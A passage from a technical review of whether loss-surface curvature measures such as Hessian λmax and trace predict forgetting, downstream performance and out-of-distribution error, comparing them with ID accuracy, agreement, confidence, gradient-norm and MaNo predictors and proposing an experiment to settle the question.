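Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this account by pretraining small language models with SAM or AdamW. They fine-tuned models with 60 million weights on computer code until the SAM and AdamW versions reached the same loss on code. Pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 in the AdamW version and 0.1 in the SAM version. The SAM version also had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the rise in loss, especially for models trained on more data.

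They also trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with SAM for a final 50 billion tokens. The table shows how much less benchmark performance this model lost than one trained the usual way.

| Change to the model | Reduction in loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
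| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | None |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 40% |

Before any of these changes, the SAM model scored slightly lower on the same benchmarks, 42.9 against 43.2. Training for flatness made the model more robust to changes in its weights but did not improve its performance without them. Watts and colleagues also expected SAM with small batches to lower mainly the trace, and they measured curvature along the fine-tuning direction, so their results provide little evidence about λmax.

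*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) examines the opposite kind of forgetting in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. After fine-tuning, the experiment resumed training on the original data and tracked the loss on the fine-tuning data. For a step −ηd, the change in that loss is approximately

−ηgᵀd + ½η²dᵀHd,

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian on the fine-tuning data. If the gradients on the two datasets are perpendicular, the first term is zero, but the second can still raise the loss. The curvature term became more important as the share of fine-tuning data in the earlier mixture increased. The extra curvature lay specifically along the direction of the resumed training. This supports curvature as a cause of forgetting, but the relevant quantity is again dᵀHd rather than λmax.

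### The trace and downstream performance

Researchers have studied whether curvature predicts a language model's usefulness on later tasks since at least 2022, when Liu, Xie and colleagues published *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They pretrained models on artificial text until the loss was close to its theoretical minimum. In one experiment, they trained two models with 235 million weights each, one normally and one with an extra objective designed to make its features less useful for other tasks. They then trained a linear classifier on each model's frozen features.

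| Pretraining | Pretraining loss | Trace of the Hessian | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.20 | 8.01 | 55.7% |
| With the extra objective | 3.20 | 19.34 | 50.2% |

In a comparison across model sizes, the Hessian trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%, again with almost the same pretraining loss. However, larger models may have better features for reasons unrelated to flatness, and the extra objective harmed the features by design.

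Liu and colleagues also explain why longer training might lower the trace. Even a perfect language model cannot be certain of the next word, so the gradients from individual examples never vanish. At a perfect solution, the covariance of these gradients equals the Hessian. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting gradient noise slowly moves the weights toward solutions with a lower trace.

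Later work supports their premise that pretraining loss doesn't fully predict downstream performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that two OLMo-2 models trained with stronger weight decay had higher pretraining losses (2.62 and 2.71) than a third model (2.61) but performed better after fine-tuning.

The evidence that the trace is the missing predictor is weaker. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four datasets from real customers. Among models with equal validation loss, the trace of the Fisher information matrix did not reliably improve predictions of output quality. The Muon optimizer also reached flatter minima than AdamW on all four datasets but did not improve quality on the task. These results don't directly contradict Liu and colleagues, who measured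 curvature before the model adapted to the new task rather than afterward.

### Errors on new inputs with fixed weights

Liu and colleagues mainly tested models on text from the pretraining distribution and left systematic OOD tests to future work. One of their theorems does involve a shift, from pretraining a small transformer on balanced strings of brackets to counting the imbalance in random strings. The flattest solution learns features that make this counting possible, but the theorem applies after the output layer is refit on labeled examples from the new task. It therefore describes adaptation to a shift rather than error with all the weights fixed.

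Chen and colleagues extend their bound to changed inputs by treating replacing one token with another as a change to the weights of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. In the Qwen2.5-7B example, the guarantee still falls to 0.5 once the replaced tokens' vectors move a combined distance of 0.0038. Chen and colleagues call this analysis heuristic and note that only a small fraction of token replacements have negligible effects.

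Experiments are scarce too. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) measured sharpness in a small language experiment but omitted accuracy on corrupted inputs because no suitable test set existed. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses OOD performance more directly, in models that control robots. It hypothesizes that fine-tuning for lower worst-case sharpness raises the success rate on combinations of images and instructions absent from the fine-tuning data. This hypothesis concerns a training method rather than a way to rank models trained alike.

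The clearest comparison among language models trained alike is of BERT models tested on HANS, where lower adaptive sharpness was not reliably associated with fewer errors. Those models are small by current standards, and none of these studies tests whether λmax predicts the OOD error of a language model with billions of weights.

Such a test is now practical. If computing time is proportional to the number of weights, a model with a billion weights would need about half an hour on the same eight processors for 40 Lanczos steps over 10 million tokens. Measuring λmax for 50 copies fine-tuned with different random seeds would then take about a day.

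## Does curvature add anything to simpler predictors?

Even if λmax correlates with OOD error, it is useful only if it improves on predictors that people already have or can obtain with less computation. The most obvious one is ID accuracy. On ImageNet, 40 Lanczos steps on the full training set take about 4,000 times as much computation as classifying the 50,000 validation images, and the ten-subset procedure for comparing networks still takes about 80 times as much.

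In-distribution (ID) accuracy and λmax both require labeled data from the training distribution. Other competing predictors also use unlabeled inputs from the new distribution, which are often easy to collect.

### ID accuracy

On many distribution shifts, networks with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 networks and simpler classifiers on pairs of ID and OOD test sets. It transformed each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. When plotted against each other, the transformed ID and OOD accuracies fell close to a straight line. On CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of CIFAR-10, the line explained 99.7% of the variance in transformed OOD accuracy among 1,060 classifiers.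 On satellite images from later years, the corresponding figure was 98.4%.

For CIFAR-10.2, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted the line

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = 0.768 Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.287.

An ID accuracy of 95% becomes 1.645 after the transformation, so the line gives 0.976, which is an OOD accuracy of 83.6%. For an ID accuracy of 90%, it gives an OOD accuracy of 75.7%. We can rank networks by ID accuracy without any data from the new distribution, but to predict their OOD accuracies we need the slope and intercept, which normally come from networks whose OOD accuracy is known.

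Such a line leaves little for curvature to explain. When Miller and colleagues varied network size, regularization, the optimizer or the length of training, the networks moved along the line. Several of these settings also change λmax, but on such a shift, knowing λmax adds almost nothing to the prediction from ID accuracy. The 99.7% figure covers classifiers of very different quality, so networks with the same ID accuracy could still differ predictably in OOD accuracy. But CIFAR-10.2 has only 2,000 test images, which gives an accuracy of 85% a standard error of 0.8 points, so much of the remaining variation is probably noise.

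Miller and colleagues use a simple model to explain the line. The inputs of two classes form bell-shaped clouds of spread σ in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centers by α and the spread by γ, and also moves each center a distance β, in opposite directions along a random axis. For a linear classifier, the transformed OOD accuracy is then α/γ times the transformed ID accuracy, with an error of at most

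(β/(γσ)) √(2 ln(2/q)/d)

with probability at least 1 − q. If d = 100,000, β/(γσ) = 1 and q = 0.05, the error is at most 0.009, or about 0.15 percentage points at an accuracy of 90%. It is this small because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. A shift in the very features a network relies on isn't random, so the line may not hold.

The line fails on some real shifts. Among networks with 95% ID accuracy on tumor slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. On CIFAR-10 images with independent noise in every pixel, the line explained only 44% of the variance, compared with 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Curvature could help most on shifts like the tumor slides, where networks with equal ID accuracy differ greatly in OOD accuracy.

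### Opposite trends within one test set

ID accuracy can also mislead on part of an OOD test set even when it predicts accuracy on the whole set well. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched OOD test sets for examples on which networks with higher ID accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a new source, the Pearson correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For wild animals photographed at a new location, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, about a sixth of the total. That subset included partly hidden animals and infrared photographs.

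Suppose, for example, that network B has higher ID accuracy than network A. On 77% of the new images, A is right 80% of the time and B 79%. On the other 23%, A is right 50% of the time and B 70%. B then has the higher overall accuracy, 76.9% against 73.1%, although A is more accurate on the larger group of images.

The search minimizes the correlation, so a negative value among the networks used in the search would prove little. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore evaluated the subsets on separate networks and found that random subsets kept the positive trend. Subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 made up half of a dataset of online comments but only 6% of PACS. λmax has the same limitation as ID accuracy because it also gives each network a single value.

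*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) derives conditions under which a shift reveals whether a network relies on spurious correlations. Under those conditions, ID and OOD accuracy should not be strongly positively correlated, but on most popular benchmarks they are. A study of λmax on those benchmarks would therefore mostly cover shifts where ID accuracy already predicts OOD accuracy. A later version of the paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the spurious correlations.

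### The geometry of internal features

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues) proposes a competing predictor that uses the same kind of data as λmax. The predictor is the effective dimension of the features in a network's second-to-last layer. This is roughly the number of directions over which the features of one class spread, counting only spread that matters for separating the classes.

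They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three seeds. They then froze the features, trained a new linear classifier on CIFAR-100, and measured its accuracy. The table gives the correlation of that accuracy with each predictor.

| Architecture | ID accuracy | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
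| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Networks whose features had a higher effective dimension did better on the new task. One sentence in the text says the opposite, but the plots clearly show this relationship. The new classifier learns from labeled CIFAR-100 images, so the result is about how reusable the features are. It doesn't show that effective dimension predicts OOD error when the weights are fixed. The learning rate and weight decay also varied within each architecture, so effective dimension may partly be a proxy for those settings.

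In a second test, Chou and colleagues used 20 architectures that PyTorch offers with two sets of ImageNet weights, an older set and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. Across nine new tasks, choosing the set by feature geometry was right 73.02% of the time, compared with 37.22% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy. Since choosing by ImageNet accuracy always means choosing the newer weights, always choosing the older ones would have been right about 63% of the time, and a fairer estimate of the gain is about ten percentage points. This estimate is uncertain because 73.02% of the 180 possible comparisons is not a whole number, which suggests that the two percentages cover different sets of comparisons.

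### Confidence and agreement on unlabeled data

Thresholded confidence, a method Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates OOD error using only a network's output probabilities and its known ID error. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar inputs below it equals the ID error. The estimate is the share of new inputs below the same threshold. For example, suppose a network has an ID error of 8%, and 8% of familiar images have a confidence below 0.7. If 25% of the new images fall below 0.7, the estimated OOD error is 25%.

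Baek and colleagues instead use agreement, the share of inputs that two networks classify the same way. On shifts where ID and OOD accuracy follow a line, they found that ID and OOD agreement follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the agreement line can supply the missing slope and intercept. For CIFAR-10.2, its slope is 0.839 and its intercept is −0.226, which gives a predicted OOD accuracy of 87.6% for a network with 95% ID accuracy. That is four points higher than the accuracy line predicts. On most of the shifts they tested, the two lines were closer.

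The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of each method's accuracy estimates. The agreement column is for a refined version of the agreement method that also uses each network's agreement with the others.

| Shift | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (re-created test set) | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 (re-created test set) | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images from later years | 1.30 | 1.53 |
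| Tumor slides from a new hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 |

The refined method needs at least three networks, but these can be checkpoints saved during a single training run. With checkpoints, its estimates were off by an average of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2. Unlike λmax, agreement also lets a user detect unreliable estimates without labels. On the tumor slides, for example, a line explained only 23% of the variance in agreement, a sign that the estimates there were unreliable.

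### Gradient norms and MaNo

Two newer scores rank shifted datasets for one network, so they compete with curvature as predictors of how its error differs between datasets. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) labels each new input with the network's predicted class if the confidence exceeds 0.5, and with a random class otherwise. It then computes the loss gradient with respect to the final layer's weights and uses the gradient's size as the score. A larger gradient suggests more errors. This requires no retraining, unlike the earlier method ProjNorm, which fine-tunes the whole network on the new data.

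*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) needs no gradients. It turns the class scores into probabilities, averages their fourth powers over all inputs and classes, and takes the fourth root. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.76, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.53, so a higher value means greater confidence. When the softmax probabilities are too close to uniform on average, it replaces eᶻ in the softmax formula with 1 + z + z²/2, which reduces the effect of errors in the scores.

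The table shows the share of variance in accuracy across shifted datasets that each score explains, averaged over three architectures.

| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Gradient norm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.926 | 0.970 | 0.996 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of familiar classes) | 0.823 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| OfficeHome (new styles) | 0.480 | 0.837 | 0.854 |

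These are the best results among the methods described here, but they may not carry over to ranking networks. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods, including thresholded confidence, agreement and MaNo, on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained networks. The methods, none of which uses the Hessian, did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

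Confidence-based methods are particularly weak when a spurious correlation breaks. Yu and colleagues explain in their survey that a network that has learned the correlation can remain confident on the inputs it gets wrong. Measuring curvature on the new inputs is unlikely to fix this, since confident mistakes also have low curvature.

### Direct comparisons with curvature

Two experiments compare curvature with simpler predictors, but neither uses λmax. Vedantam and colleagues found that adding sharpness to ID error did not improve predictions of OOD error. Park and colleagues used curvature to detect unseen classes, not to estimate error, and their detector did slightly better than one based on the network's highest output probability.

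For the between-dataset claim, there is also a mathematical reason to expect λmax to overlap somewhat with the gradient norm. In a two-class network, let z be an input's features and p the probability of the predicted class. With the predicted class as the label, the loss gradient with respect to the final layer has length (1 − p)‖z‖, and the top eigenvalue of that layer's Hessian is p(1 − p)‖z‖². For inputs with equally long features, both fall as p rises from 0.5 to 1, so they rank the inputs identically. They can still rank whole datasets differently, because gradients from different inputs may cancel, unlike curvatures. The full network's Hessian also includes the earlier layers. Any advantage of λmax over the gradient norm would have to come from these differences.

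### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test of the between-network claim has to measure what λmax adds to ID accuracy, on networks and shifts that played no part in fitting the prediction. It could work as follows:

1. Train 500 networks on one task, in 20 groups of 25. Within a group, only the random seed differs. Architecture, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, augmentation and training length vary between groups.
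2. Choose several shifts in advance, including some that break a spurious correlation and some on which ID accuracy is a poor guide.
3. Measure λmax for every network with one fixed procedure, and settle its details before looking at any OOD errors.
4. On half of the groups and half of the shifts, fit the formula y − ȳ = b(x − x̄) + c(ℓ − ℓ̄). Here y is the transformed OOD accuracy, x is the transformed ID accuracy, ℓ is the logarithm of λmax, and a bar marks the group's average. Fit a baseline without the last term.
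5. Use both formulas to rank the networks within each remaining group on the remaining shifts. The difference in Kendall's τ with the true ranking is what λmax adds.

Subtracting the group averages removes the effects of the training settings and of how hard each shift is. If the coefficient c has a different sign on the new shifts than on the old ones, λmax will make the ranking worse. This could happen, because the sign of the correlation has varied so much between studies. A second baseline should include average confidence on in-distribution data, which takes almost no computation and strongly affects λmax.

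The tumor slides would be a good choice of task because repeated runs differed widely in OOD accuracy, which gives λmax large differences to predict. The standard deviation across runs was 6.4 points. Sampling error on the 85,054 test images would be only about 0.16 points if the images were independent. If λmax were unrelated to OOD error, its average τ over the ten remaining groups would fall between −0.09 and 0.09 in 95% of cases on any one shift, so even a weak relation would be detectable.

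Salaudeen and colleagues set a precedent for using different networks to select images, tune the method and test it, and for using many networks. They kept adding networks until one more changed the overall correlation by less than 1%, which took 610 networks for the tumor slides and 1,010 for VLCS. Measuring λmax for every network would add considerably to the computation, but less so if it were measured on large fixed subsets of the training set.

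A simpler experiment could test the between-dataset claim by keeping one network fixed and computing λmax of the Gauss-Newton matrix on many shifted datasets with familiar classes. It should use the same number of images from each dataset so that sampling bias is more comparable. It should also compare λmax with MaNo and the gradient norm, mostly on natural shifts, because MaNo already explains 99.6% of the variance on corrupted CIFAR-10 and λmax could hardly do better there.
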